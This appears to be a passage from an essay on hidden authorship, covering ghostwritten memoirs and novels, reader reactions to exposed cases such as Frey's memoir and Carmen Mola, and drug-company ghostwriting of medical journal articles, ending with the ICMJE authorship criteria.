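| "As told to" | *The Autobiography of Malcolm X*, as told to Alex Haley | The client talked and the other person wrote |

"As told to" is the most informative of these credits because it shows who did what. "With" is vaguer, but it appears on the cover, where people see it before they buy the book. Acknowledgements vary widely in how much they reveal. The cancer doctor David Agus planned to thank his collaborator, Kristin Loberg, as "a remarkably talented writer", and most people could work out what that meant. When a ghostwriter is thanked as a friend, readers have almost no way to tell that the friend helped write the book.

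Clients occasionally explain in the text why they used a ghostwriter. According to Anderson, Whoopi Goldberg wrote in the last chapter of her ghostwritten book that she had meant to write it herself, "couldn't quite pull it off" and looked for help. This is franker than most credits, but readers only reach it at the end.

Some clients deny having had a ghostwriter, and they may even believe it. When the *New York Times* reported on ghostwritten cookbooks, the actor Gwyneth Paltrow and the television cook Rachael Ray both rejected its account. A ghostwriter discusses the dispute in The Rumpus' *Ghosts Are Real, At Least In Publishing* (2012). Paltrow's collaborator, Julia Turshen, had listed the cookbook on her website and published an essay about working on it, so the newspaper was probably about right. The ghostwriter, who had also had a client deny using one, attributed Paltrow's denial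 to semantics and misunderstanding. A cook who invented the dishes may sincerely feel that she wrote the cookbook, even if somebody else wrote every sentence.

### *Profiles in Courage*

Kennedy's book about eight senators who defied public opinion came out in 1956 and won the Pulitzer Prize for biography the next year. Rumours that he had not written it began early. In the oral history *John B. Oakes* (Columbia University Libraries, 2006), the journalist John Oakes recalls asking an editor from Harper's, the book's publisher, about the rumours over dinner. The editor was visibly annoyed and spent the rest of the meal insisting that Kennedy was the author.

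The accusation reached television in December 1957, when the columnist Drew Pearson told Mike Wallace on ABC that Kennedy was the only man he knew of who had "won a Pulitzer Prize for a book that was ghostwritten for him". Wallace asked who had written it. Pearson could not remember, but said he knew it for a fact, and later named Sorensen. Wallace tells the story in the first chapter of his memoir, reprinted in Delmarva Public Media's *Mike Wallace, Interviewer* (2005).

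Kennedy's lawyer, Clark Clifford, and Kennedy's brother Robert met the president of ABC Television, Oliver Treyz, to demand an apology. Clifford said many years later that Kennedy's father had told him to "sue the bastards for fifty million dollars". Pearson and Wallace refused to apologise. Treyz, facing a threat of libel proceedings, apologised himself before the next programme. He said "We deeply regret this error", reading from a text that Clifford had written for him.

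The apology is poor evidence about the book, since Treyz wanted to avoid a lawsuit and had no special knowledge of how Kennedy wrote the book. Sorensen, who knew the truth but worked for Kennedy, also signed an affidavit denying Pearson's claim.

Sorensen gave a fuller account in his 2008 memoir, *Counselor*. History News Network's *Sorensen Finally Admits Collaborating on JFK's 'Profiles in Courage'* lists the main admissions: he "did a first draft of most chapters", helped choose the words of many sentences, and had probably "privately boasted or indirectly hinted" that he wrote much of the book. In passages quoted on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, he says Kennedy sent almost daily instructions and dictated drafts from Florida, and worked especially hard on the first and last chapters.

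Sorensen also took money for it. According to BookPage, Kennedy had been giving him half the income from articles Sorensen ghosted, but *Profiles* sold so well that Kennedy paid him a large flat fee instead. Sorensen would not say how much it was, but he places the offer in 1957, just after the prize.

Other people worked on the book too. The JFK Library's *Part 2, Chapter 3* describes a March 1955 folder containing a study by the Georgetown historian Jules Davids of Daniel Webster, one of the book's eight senators. In the Washington Examiner's *Ghost’s Story*, the historian Michael Birkner says that Kennedy had the idea for the book and paid both Davids and Sorensen to write parts of it, and that Sorensen wrote more and earned far more. Kennedy tried to write the chapter on John Quincy Adams himself but got bogged down. He marked up the drafts and sent them to leading scholars, including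 Allan Nevins of Columbia. They corrected errors and smoothed the prose, and were impressed that a busy senator could produce such work.

There is now little disagreement about the drafting. *Theodore Sorensen and ‘Profiles in Courage’* (McLellan, 2010) quotes Herbert Parmet's 1980 study, which concluded that Kennedy served mainly as an overseer "or, more charitably, as a sponsor and editor", and that the literary craftsmanship was Sorensen's. Robert Dallek thinks Kennedy did more, dictating final versions of chapters from material others had given him. *A front-row view of JFK's presidency*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Sorensen admitted in his memoir to writing most of the first drafts but denied that he should get the credit as author. These positions are consistent because Sorensen thought the author was the person who had the idea, directed the work and approved the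 result. By Amazon's test of who produced the first wording, most of the book would be Sorensen's.

Richard Bernstein responded to the revelations with "So what?" and argued that Kennedy had supervised the work much as judges supervise the clerks who draft their opinions. Birkner replies that a prizewinning book needs a higher standard than a throwaway book on public affairs, and that Kennedy could not have won if the board had known. Birkner seems right, because judges don't receive literary prizes for their clerks' prose, and the Pulitzer board was rewarding Kennedy for writing he had mostly delegated. If Kennedy had published the same text without entering it for prizes, the preface's thanks to Sorensen for "invaluable assistance in the assembly and preparation" of the material would still have understated Sorensen's role, but less would have been at stake.

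### Who answers for mistakes

Kristi Noem, then governor of South Dakota, published her memoir *No Going Back* in May 2024. Advance copies contained the sentence "I remember when I met with North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un", but a local newspaper found no record of such a meeting. Crowley (2024), in *South Dakota Gov. Kristi Noem’s new book contains 3 questionable anecdotes*, quotes her spokesman, who said the book had "two small errors" and "This has been communicated to the ghostwriter and editor."

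The Dakota Scout's *Gov. Kristi Noem blames ghostwriter, editor for 'small errors' in upcoming book* and Anderson both treat the spokesman's statement as an accusation. He only said whom he had told, but he had no other reason to mention a ghostwriter most readers had never heard of, and doing so suggested that the mistake was someone else's.

The excuse was weak because Noem had narrated the audiobook, as SDPB's *Noem memoir getting correction ahead of Tuesday release* (2024) points out, and Crowley cites a report that her recording included the Kim story. The ghostwriter may have misunderstood something she said, or she may have told it that way, but she had read aloud a story about her own life that did not happen. Her publisher promised to remove the passage and said in a statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Kristi Noem book publisher to remove Kim Jong Un anecdote* (2024),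 that further questions "should be referred to the author". Noem eventually came close to accepting responsibility. "This anecdote I should not have put in the book," she said in an interview that Vargas describes in *Kristi Noem on Retraction*.

The Agus case is less clear-cut, because a client can't recognise a copied paragraph as easily as an invented meeting. In March 2023 the *Los Angeles Times* found extensive plagiarism in four books he had produced with Loberg, including whole pages copied from blogs and news articles. Agus apologised, but also pointed to his collaborator. The College Fix's *More plagiarism found in doctor’s previous three books as well* quotes a magazine's summary of his account, in which he had dictated the substance, she had "added the color", and her contract required plagiarism checks, which she assured him she had run several times.

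Loberg accepted "complete responsibility" for any errors and called them inadvertent. She knew of the danger, since in 2014 she had written a blog post urging other writers to use the plagiarism checker iThenticate. The newspaper found the copying by running the manuscripts through the same program, which the publisher could also have done.

Others had reason to be suspicious before that. The Los Angeles Times article *Nine months after scandal, publishers are still sorting out a plagiarism mess* (2023) counts 45 titles crediting Loberg between 2006 and 2022, though comparable ghostwriters often spend a year or more on one book. She also reused text between clients. Parts of Agus's *The End of Illness* appeared in David Perlmutter's *Grain Brain*, and a decade later a long passage from *Grain Brain* appeared in another Agus manuscript. Publishers had often recommended her to clients.

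Many readers blamed the doctor anyway. In the Los Angeles Times piece *Dr. Davis Agus’ plagiarism isn’t just his ghostwriter’s fault* (2023), a textbook writer says that authors can almost recite their books by the time they submit them, and that Agus appeared not to have reviewed his. Agus took credit for the book's expertise, so he was also responsible for reading the manuscript.

The publishers' corrections made the books more accurate but made it harder to see who wrote them. Simon & Schuster reworked or cut the copied passages in six books by Agus and the CNN doctor Sanjay Gupta, and Loberg's name disappeared from the credits and acknowledgements of the latest Kindle editions. The delayed Agus book came out in December 2023 with only subtle changes to the text but without its tribute to her. Much of her work presumably remains in the books.

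Loberg could sign a warranty and accept the blame. A client who gets a draft from a chatbot has nobody to share the responsibility with. People can still blame a helper who used one, as the novelist Mia Ballard did when she said that someone she had hired used AI.

### Whose consent counts

There is a decent ethical case for ghostwriting. Unlike someone whose words are plagiarized, the ghostwriter agrees to the arrangement and gets paid, often well. The client supplies the ideas or the life story and approves the text. Ghostwriting also helps people who have something worth saying but can't write well to publish, if they can afford it.

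All of this is about fairness between the writer and the client. Readers did not sign the contract, so Moehringer's consent cannot waive their complaint. If the cover misleads them about something they care about, they have a grievance even if the ghostwriter is happy. Using a language model instead of a ghostwriter removes the hired writer's consent and pay from the argument, but readers still have the same complaint.

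How serious it is depends on what they use the name for, and this varies by genre.

Political speeches are the easiest case. Listeners are partly aware of the speechwriter, as Fisk noted, and they want to learn what the president will commit to. The literacy scholar Deborah Brandt's 2007 essay *Who's the President?* treats ghostwriting as ordinary work in organisations, where staff write what their superiors sign. On this view, a signature mostly shows who has the authority to issue a text. Speechwriters traditionally protect the arrangement by keeping quiet. When someone asked Sorensen who wrote the most famous line of Kennedy's inaugural address, he replied "Ask not!", according to Brookings.

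This defence works less well for people who read the speech later. A historian studying how a president thought may mistake an aide's phrasing for the president's own. Anderson cites a 1953 article, "Ghost Writing and History", which noted that scholars of the time could use "ghostwriting" and "forgery" interchangeably.

A ghostwritten memoir can keep Lejeune's contract about whose life it was if the client supplies the facts and checks them properly, which is why Noem's anecdote was worse than any amount of hired prose. But the voice can still mislead, and Harry's readers may be wrong about how funny or thoughtful he is. Crediting the ghostwriter on the cover with the word "with" would easily fix most of this.

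Ghostwriting is harder to defend in novels, because a novel isn't an account of the client's life that the client can vouch for. Readers admire a novel mostly for its invention and its sentences. A client who supplied only a premise has contributed rather little, though one who worked out the plot and characters has done a real part of the work. Readers objected when they learned that ghostwriters had worked on the celebrity novels *Girl Online* and *Nineteen Steps*, though someone who buys a celebrity's novel as a souvenir may not mind.

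Universities punish students for hiring someone to write their essays, even if the usual defences of ghostwriting apply and the writer consented and was paid, the student supplied the ideas, and the student read and approved every line. They do so because a teacher reads the essay to find out what the student can do. Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* notes that universities treat hiring a writer as even worse than copying an existing text, although only copying takes words without permission. For politicians and celebrities, by contrast, the main question is who owns the text, and hiring someone to write it is normal practice. Teachers rarely explain this difference to their students. The University of Southern California, where Agus teaches, tells its students never to present as their own "content created by others, including generative AI".

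## What readers did when hidden writers were revealed

Readers usually find out about a hidden writer after they have paid for the book. They can then ask for a refund, complain, avoid the author's next book, or do nothing. A reasonable guess is that readers tolerate hidden labour but punish false life stories, copying and false claims of personal skill. In a rough test against seven famous cases, this guess predicted people's complaints fairly well but their purchases badly.

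| Case, and when the truth came out | What readers believed | What was false | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Naked Came the Stranger*, 1969 | A Long Island housewife wrote it | About 25 journalists wrote it as a joke | Sales rose from about 20,000 to some 400,000 |
| JT LeRoy, 2005–06 | A young man drew his fiction from an abusive childhood | Laura Albert invented him and wrote the books | A film company won $116,500 from Albert at trial |
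| *A Million Little Pieces*, January 2006 | James Frey's memoir of addiction was true | Frey had made up parts of it | 1,729 buyers claimed refunds; 93,738 more copies sold in seven months |
| *How Opal Mehta Got Kissed, Got Wild, and Got a Life*, April 2006 | A Harvard student wrote an original novel | It contained passages close to other people's novels, and a firm had helped plan it | The publisher withdrew it |
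| *Girl Online*, 2014 | The YouTube star Zoe Sugg wrote her own first novel | A professional novelist had helped her write it | Complaints, but also £5.6 million in sales from two books |
| Carmen Mola, 2021 | A woman professor wrote the thrillers | Three male screenwriters wrote them | One bookshop sent its copies back; the next novel outsold the earlier ones |
| *Nineteen Steps*, 2023 | The actor Millie Bobby Brown, named alone on the cover, wrote it | She wrote it with a ghostwriter | Complaints that the ghostwriter was not on the cover |

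### A joke that sold better once people knew

In June 1966 Mike McGrady, a *Newsday* reporter, sent his colleagues a memo inviting them to write a sex novel and promising to cut any good writing. Cymes, in *Ashe, Penelope*, describes how two dozen journalists drafted sections without seeing each other's work. McGrady and the columnist Harvey Aronson then reduced 24 chapters to 14. McGrady told the publisher, Lyle Stuart, about the prank, and Stuart agreed to take the book without reading it. The novel, *Naked Came the Stranger*, was credited to an invented author, Penelope Ashe, and McGrady's sister-in-law, Billie Young, impersonated her on the jacket and on television.

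The *New York Times* explained the hoax on 7 August 1969. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mike McGrady dies at 78; journalist behind sexy bestselling hoax* (2012), about 20,000 people had bought the novel by then. Sales can hardly have been much higher, since the first printing was only 20,000 copies. The book appeared on the bestseller list on 31 August, and Cymes cites trade figures of about 90,000 sold by mid-October. Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2012) puts total sales at about 400,000, which presumably includes paperbacks.

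Later buyers were getting a famous prank, while those who bought the book before 7 August were getting one more dirty novel, which *Library Journal* dismissed as a "silly little first novel". The jump in sales is good evidence that people enjoy a hoax, but it doesn't show whether the first 20,000 buyers felt cheated. McGrady joked that they were the ones who worried him.

Readers probably hadn't lost much. Nobody bought the novel because of Ashe's earlier work, since there wasn't any, and nobody needed her to be a real housewife to enjoy it. The true story of who wrote it was also more fun than the invented one. Similarly, Robert Galbraith's crime novels sold far better once readers knew that J. K. Rowling had written them.

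### Help with a first novel

Zoe Sugg, known online as Zoella, was a 24-year-old British fashion and beauty vlogger with nearly seven million subscribers. Penguin published *Girl Online*, her novel for teenagers, in November 2014. It sold 78,109 copies in its first week, a record for a first-time author.

In her acknowledgements, Sugg thanked Siobhan Curham, who wrote young-adult novels and coached other writers. Curham had posted in August that a major publisher had hired her to write an 80,000-word novel in six weeks. Romano points out in *Confirmed* that *Girl Online* was about that length. Rumours spread on social media, and within two weeks of publication Penguin conceded that Sugg had not written the book alone. Its spokesperson told The Bookseller that Curham was "part of the editorial team", and Sugg replied on Twitter that everyone needs help with something new and that the story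 and characters were hers. That may well be true, but Sugg's fans probably assumed that she had written the sentences too.

Sugg's readers seemed to have reason to be angry. According to Publishers Weekly's *New Year, New Ways to Lose It* (2015), she had built her brand on being authentic and open with her viewers. One teenager wrote in the *Guardian* that he felt "conned". Others defended her by pointing out that *The Baby-Sitters Club* and *Sweet Valley High* had also used ghostwriters. The young-adult novelist Keren David blamed the adults, writing that Penguin could have given Curham a co-writing credit without losing sales, and that its failure to do so had an "unpleasant whiff of big business trying to mislead young consumers".

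Sales of *Girl Online* held up, reaching 343,562 copies by April 2015, more than four times its first week. Many of these must have been Christmas presents, bought by relatives who had never heard of Curham. But a sequel came out in October 2015, and The Bookseller reported that by April 2016 the two books had taken £5.6 million, more than those of any other vlogger it counted. Zoella also came top in a 2016 survey of school reading, according to the University of Dundee's *Zoella revealed as UK children’s favourite author*. The row may still have affected how she worked, since the *Guardian* announced in a headline about the sequel that Zoella "goes it alone".

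Millie Bobby Brown was more open about her help, publicly thanking Kathleen McGurl, the novelist who worked with her on *Nineteen Steps*, but the cover carried only Brown's name. Anderson quotes a social media post telling Brown that she should be ashamed, because the ghostwriter "was the one who actually wrote the book" and should have been named on the cover. The person who posted it was offended on McGurl's behalf, although McGurl had agreed to the arrangement and taken the fee.

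Brown told people about the ghostwriter and got the complaint anyway, which suggests that secrecy isn't the only thing readers mind. It is hard to say how many readers agreed with the complaint, or whether those who did had bought the book.

### A memoir and its refunds

James Frey was the real author of *A Million Little Pieces*, but parts of the life it described were false, so his case helps to separate false authorship from false content.

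James Frey published *A Million Little Pieces* in 2003 as a memoir of his addiction and recovery. Oprah Winfrey picked it for her television book club in the autumn of 2005, and sales rose sharply. In January 2006 the website The Smoking Gun compared his story with police and court records. The records contradicted what he had written about criminal charges, jail terms and being a fugitive, among other claims, according to a note on the book's Goodreads page. On 26 January Frey and his publisher, part of Random House, acknowledged that he had made up parts of the book. Winfrey, who had at first defended him, berated him on her programme.

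Readers in several parts of the country sued over Frey's memoir, arguing that they had paid for a true story. A lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, quoted by KSL, knew of no other consumer-fraud case over a memoir and doubted that the readers would have won. Random House and Frey settled for up to $2.35 million without admitting wrongdoing.

Anyone who had bought the book by 26 January 2006 could claim the full list price, $23.95 for the hardback or $14.95 for the paperback. According to CBS News' *Agreement Reached In James Frey Suits*, buyers needed a receipt or other proof of purchase, such as page 163 of the hardback or the front cover of the paperback. They also had to sign a sworn statement that they had bought the book because they believed it was a memoir.

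The lawyers advertised the offer in 962 newspapers and elsewhere. HeraldNet's *1,729 little claims against James Frey* (2007) reports how the money was spent:

- $27,348 in refunds, on 1,729 claims
- $783,000 in legal fees
- $432,000 for publicising and running the settlement
- about $180,000 to three charities

This adds up to a little over $1.4 million, matching the total in The Week's *James Frey's book settlement*. Readers received about 2 per cent of it. The average claim was $15.82, so if each claim covered one copy at list price, roughly nine in ten were for paperbacks.

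KSL gives total sales of 3.5 million copies. The share of buyers who claimed was therefore roughly:

1,729 ÷ 3,500,000 ≈ 0.05%, or one in 2,000

Some of the other 1,999 may have minded but not claimed a refund. The notices appeared in the summer of 2007, a year and a half after the scandal, and many people would have lost the book or given it away by then. Others never saw the notices. Those who did had to tear up a book and swear a statement for the price of a paperback, a lot of trouble even for somebody who is quite annoyed. But hardly anyone tried to get more. The draft of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment and Order* (2007) lists one buyer who opted out and no objections filed with the court.

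The readers' lawyer, Larry Drury, told the judge that the book had "amazingly" remained a bestseller for another 26 weeks. In the seven months after the controversy began, it sold 93,738 copies, or 54 for every refund claim. The people who bought these copies could easily have known what they were getting.

Still, Frey's sales had dropped steeply. The 93,738 copies sold in seven months average about 13,000 a month. The roughly 3.4 million sold earlier average about 100,000 a month, even if they are spread evenly over the nearly three years since publication. Sales would have fallen anyway as the effect of Winfrey's endorsement faded, and the two totals may not count the same editions. But the figures are consistent with many readers having heard the news and decided not to buy the book.

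Random House also agreed to print a warning in the book that parts of it might be inaccurate. In this case, readers' complaints led to a disclosure that later buyers could see.

### Invented people with invented lives

In the 1990s the writer Laura Albert invented JT LeRoy, a young man who had supposedly grown up with poverty, drugs and sexual abuse. Three books of fiction appeared under his name, supposedly based on these experiences. Albert talked to people as LeRoy by telephone and email, and from 2001 her partner's sibling, Savannah Knoop, played him in public in a wig and sunglasses. *New York* magazine exposed the invention in October 2005, and the *New York Times* identified Knoop in January 2006, during the Frey scandal.

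Despite their similarities, the two cases differ because Albert's books were labelled as fiction. A reader could not easily have sworn to buying *Sarah*, the first of them, believing it was a memoir. The false claims were about the author rather than the events in the book, and most of them had spread through publicity.

Antidote International Films, which had signed a contract with "LeRoy" to film *Sarah*, took Albert to court. The company still wanted to make the film after the hoax was exposed. The director became keen to include the hoax, but he needed the rights to Albert's own story, and she refused to sell them. In June 2007 a jury found that signing the contract as LeRoy was fraud and awarded Antidote $116,500. The judge later added $350,000 in legal fees, and the two sides eventually settled.

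So the jury punished a false signature on a contract. Readers who had felt for LeRoy had no contract, and some of them don't seem to have wanted a guarantee of who the author was. The writer and actor Lena Dunham, who said LeRoy had taken over her imagination for a year, wondered in 2013 why an author's identity should matter at all if the book had worked.

Spanish readers had a stronger reason to care who Carmen Mola was. Mola was credited with a violent detective trilogy that began in 2018 with *The Gypsy Bride* and sold hundreds of thousands of copies. Her publisher, Alfaguara, admitted from the start that the name was a pseudonym. In October 2021 Mola won the Planeta Prize, worth more than $1 million, and three male screenwriters, Jorge Díaz, Agustín Martínez and Antonio Mercero, collected it.

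America Reads Spanish's *The truth about Spain’s mystery novelist Carmen Mola* reports that the authors insist they hid behind a name, not a woman. That defence would be fair if they had used only a pseudonym, but they also supplied a biography describing Mola as a university professor who lived in Madrid with her husband and three sons. Casey's *Behind a top female name in Spanish crime fiction* describes how Mola's editor at Alfaguara wrote in 2018 that the author could even be a man, but in the same account quoted this biography and a supposed interview in which Mola used female pronouns. A French correspondent who had spoken to the editor repeated the biography in his newspaper and later called it a deception.

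Other people had made decisions because they believed the author was a woman. The government of Castilla-La Mancha had chosen *The Gypsy Bride* for a book club of women authors, and Women & Co., a feminist bookshop in Madrid, had displayed it prominently. After the ceremony, the shop posted a video of its staff taking the copies off the shelves to return to the publisher, and noted that women had written only 32 per cent of the books registered in Spain in 2018. The shop objected that three men had taken a place meant for a woman, which would be true regardless of how good the novels were or whether the men had written every word themselves.

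Book buyers in general seem to have kept buying Mola's novels. The prizewinning *La Bestia* came out weeks later with Mola's name still on the cover, and Planeta describes it as Mola's best-selling novel. That claim comes from the publisher's own publicity, and a winner of the country's richest book prize would normally sell well. But a year after the revelation, the next book, *Las madres*, was fourth on a bestseller list in El Mundo (2022), in its fourth week there. By then it was widely known that Carmen Mola was three men, and the name was an openly shared pseudonym, much like Erin Hunter.

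### The novel that the publisher took back

Kaavya Viswanathan was a Harvard student when Little, Brown published her first novel, *How Opal Mehta Got Kissed, Got Wild, and Got a Life*, in 2006. Much of the publicity was about her age and her reported advance of around $500,000 for two books. In April, Harvard's student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*, found many passages that closely resembled two novels by Megan McCafferty. Viswanathan said she had absorbed McCafferty's writing without realising it. Little, Brown withdrew the book within days. After reporters found similarities to other novels, it cancelled a revised edition and the second book.

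The copying also drew attention to Alloy Entertainment, a book packager, roughly the modern name for a fiction syndicate. Alloy said it had helped Viswanathan with the concept and plot but had not written the text. It shared the copyright with her, and its name was on the copyright page, though few people seem to have noticed it before the plagiarism came to light.

The book's own publisher withdrew it when McCafferty's publisher had an obvious legal complaint. It is the only one of the seven books that disappeared from sale, but this doesn't prove that readers punish copying, because they never got the chance to show whether they would have kept buying it. We also can't tell how much they minded the packager, since the news about Alloy arrived together with the news about the copying, though Alloy's other books for teenagers went on selling.

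### Who did the punishing

The guess that readers tolerate hidden writers fits *Naked Came the Stranger* and, if sales are the test, *Girl Online*. The main evidence against it is that V. C. Andrews's royalties dipped after her ghostwriter became known. Unlike readers of *Naked Came the Stranger*, her buyers had expected one particular woman's imagination. *Nineteen Steps* also fits poorly, because Brown had not hidden her ghostwriter.

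Readers reacted to false life stories in different ways. Some of Frey's readers sued, and many others probably stopped buying his work. Mola's novels and *Naked Came the Stranger* also came with false biographies, but they sold better after the truth came out. The most likely explanation is that readers relied on some of these stories more than others. A reader with a drinking problem might have taken Frey's recovery as evidence that they could recover too, whereas it is hard to think of any decision that depended on Penelope Ashe, *Naked Came the Stranger*'s supposed author, being a housewife.

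Newspapers reported Sugg's false claim of personal skill, but it did her little visible harm, perhaps because many fans wanted a souvenir. A novelist known for beautiful sentences would have had more to lose.

In most of these cases, the serious penalties came from businesses rather than ordinary readers. A publisher withdrew *Opal Mehta* over a copyright problem, a film company sued Albert over a contract, and a bookshop returned Mola's novels because they had been on a shelf reserved for women. Ordinary buyers had less at stake, since they had lost only the price of a book, which they had often enjoyed. Frey's readers are the exception, and they needed lawyers who stood to earn far more than the readers did.

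Several of the most prominent complaints came from other writers. Keren David wrote for the same teenagers as Sugg, and two of Mola's sharpest critics were the writer Nuria Labari and the poet Laura Casielles. Writers are well placed to notice who did the work, and their complaints may be right. But they compete for sales, prizes and publishers' attention with the people they criticise, so their objections are a poor guide to what the average customer thinks.

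So the original guess needs changing. A false name seems to harm its owner most when someone made a definite decision because of it and can point to the words that misled them. Frey's readers could point to the word "memoir". Someone who buys a thriller and later learns that a language model wrote it usually has no such words to point to, unless the cover said the author was human.

### Why the evidence is thin

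These cases are a biased sample because they became famous for being unusual. Articles rarely cover readers who learned that a book was ghostwritten and didn't care, or an obscure author who lost a few hundred readers and gave up. The Nancy Drew secret came out repeatedly over decades, and most of the books' readers didn't notice. The sample also leaves out secrets that nobody has discovered, which may well outnumber the known ones.

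Sales totals have a different problem, which is that they count new buyers, while the readers with the best reason to feel cheated had already bought the book. It would be more useful to know whether the same people bought the next one. Sugg's second novel could have sold well because her fans forgave her, or because new fans replaced the ones who left, and none of these figures can show which happened. A scandal also brings publicity, which sells books to people who would otherwise never have heard of them.

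Refund claims give a minimum for how many people were unhappy, and the true number could be many times higher. Online anger can overstate the number, because posting is easy and the person posting may never have wanted the book. Mercero thought only a minority of Mola's readers were upset, but he had no way of knowing either, and with a novel coming out he had a reason to play down the anger.

All seven cases also involve books written by people. A reader who discovered that Penelope Ashe was 25 journalists could still laugh at the jokes knowing that a person had made them. How readers react to text that no person wrote is a separate question, which experiments can study more cleanly by giving two groups the same text and telling only one group that AI wrote it.

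## Medical ghostwriting and the authorship rules it produced

A hidden ghostwriter does little harm to a novel's readers, but doctors use medical journals to decide what to prescribe. If a drug company secretly writes the articles, patients who never read them may get a treatment they don't need. Hidden authorship has probably done more harm in medicine than anywhere else, and medical journals now have much stricter rules than book publishers about who counts as an author.

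### How Wyeth got its articles written

Prempro is a hormone pill for menopausal women that the drug company Wyeth began selling in the United States in the mid-1990s, when many doctors believed that such hormones protected the heart. In 2002 a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found that they did not, and that they increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke. More than 14,000 people brought breast cancer claims against Wyeth, and the litigation uncovered about 1,500 documents on how the company promoted the drug. The public can read them because the journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* intervened in the case and argued that ghostwriting undermines public health.

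Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used the documents to work out how the articles came about. She had seen them as a paid expert witness in the litigation, though nobody paid her to write about them. The usual process had five steps:

1. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings to plan publications. In 2002 management asked for at least one study a month.
2. DesignWrite, a medical writing firm working for Wyeth, wrote a first draft and revised it to suit Wyeth's comments.
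3. DesignWrite sent the approved draft to an academic it had recruited as the author, and worked in any comments that came back.
4. DesignWrite helped to submit the article, and its ghostwriters drafted replies to the journal's reviewers.
5. The journal published the article under the academic's name.

DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials. It charged $20,000, and later $25,000, for a review article, which summarises other people's research. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing, but they got a publication for very little work.

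An article by a professor was more useful to Wyeth than an advertisement. American law forbids companies to promote a drug for uses the regulator has not approved, but journal articles don't count as promotion. DesignWrite could therefore use its articles to suggest that hormones might help prevent Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and wrinkles.

Planners sometimes chose a paper's conclusion before its author. At a meeting in June 2000, they wanted a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two kinds of hormone in Prempro, caused breast cancer, and suggested an academic to sign it. The ghostwriter's instructions included explaining why progestins might not be responsible. The article came out in 2003, after the big trial's results had been published. Its message to doctors was that laboratory studies had given no physiological grounds for blaming progestin.

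Some of the academics took the job seriously. Sandra Leiblum asked DesignWrite whether she would really be "more of an 'editor'" than the main writer. She then found many factual errors and too much emphasis on hormones in the outline, and refused to sign until the firm had made her changes. Another academic tried and failed to have the ghostwriter credited as a co-author. In general, Wyeth tolerated revisions that kept its marketing messages. When someone asked whether new authors could reuse old papers, a Wyeth employee advised giving them the ghostwriter's draft, adding that "you can plagiarize the way we did when we wrote papers in college".

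Readers could not tell Leiblum's article from one that an academic had barely looked at. *Ghostwriting* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, points out that readers expect the named academics to have done the work and written it up using their own expertise. Doctors had good reason to care, because they were relying on an independent expert's judgement of the evidence.

Wyeth did disclose some of its funding. In 2001 it paid $413,140.60 for a meeting of experts, a journal supplement on hormones and breast health, and the accreditation that let doctors earn training credit by reading it. The supplement went to 128,000 doctors. It acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and stated that the opinions were the authors' own. It did not mention that DesignWrite had drafted the articles or that Wyeth's marketing staff had commented on them. Like the notice in V. C. Andrews's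 posthumous novels, this partial disclosure made readers less likely to suspect the truth.

Fugh-Berman concludes that such articles "almost certainly contributed" to the use of hormones by millions of women who had no medical need for them. Her judgement is plausible, but the documents can't show how much the articles added to the influence of sales representatives and doctors' existing beliefs. She writes that doctors were already prescribing oestrogen to millions of healthy women by the early 1970s, long before Wyeth hired DesignWrite.

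Merck did the same as Wyeth with its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, which it withdrew in 2004 because the drug increased the risk of heart attacks. The lawsuits that followed exposed Merck's internal documents, which Joseph Ross and three colleagues examined in *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (2008). They found that Merck's staff, sometimes with a publishing firm, had prepared reports of clinical trials and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. For review articles, the recruited academic was often the only listed author, and Merck offered a fee. Of 24 trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. Merck denied any wrongdoing, according to Our Bodies Ourselves' *More Controversy Surrounding Merck and Vioxx*.

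### How common hidden authors were

Lawsuits reveal the worst cases, so we can't use them to work out how many ordinary articles had a hidden author. To estimate this, Joseph Wislar and three editors from the medical journal *JAMA* took articles published in 2008 in six leading medical journals and surveyed each article's corresponding author. About 70 per cent replied. They counted both ghost authors, such as paid writers or statisticians who contributed substantially but went unnamed, and honorary authors, such as heads of department who were named as authors but did little or nothing. A drug company's article could easily have both.

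The figures below come from *Ghost guardians* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011), *Phantom and parasitical menaces* (Times Higher Education) and the original survey of articles published in 1996, *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* (Flanagin and colleagues, 1998).

| Share of articles with | 1996 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| A ghost author | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| An honorary author | 19.3% | 17.6% |
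| An honorary author (research articles only) | 16.3% | 25% |
| Either or both | 29% | 21% |

The fall in ghost authorship looks like modest progress, but only three journals were in both surveys, so it may partly reflect the choice of journals. The survey also relied on respondents to admit something embarrassing. Journals that required authors to list each person's contribution did no better than journals that didn't, which suggests that requiring these lists may not solve the problem.

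The Scholarly Kitchen also cited a survey of professional medical writers, in which 42 per cent of the writers' contributions in 2008 went unacknowledged. It misreported the figure as the share of articles that were ghostwritten, and a commenter corrected it. Most articles presumably had no professional writer.

Researchers who check records find far more hidden authors than researchers who rely on surveys. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007), in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, compared the original plans for company-run trials with the published articles and found that important contributors had disappeared in about 75 per cent of cases. *Ghostwriters in the scientific world* repeats this figure, though most of the missing people were statisticians rather than writers. There is a similar gap for honorary authors. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024),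 in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, pooled many surveys. The rate was 18 per cent when researchers saw the official authorship criteria and judged for themselves, but 51 per cent when the surveys compared people's actual contributions with the criteria. Some of these researchers may have been lying, but many probably had a generous idea of what an author is.

### Credit and accountability

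The criteria come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and many medical journals follow them. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must:

1. contribute substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. draft the work, or review it critically for important intellectual content;
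3. approve the final version; and
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

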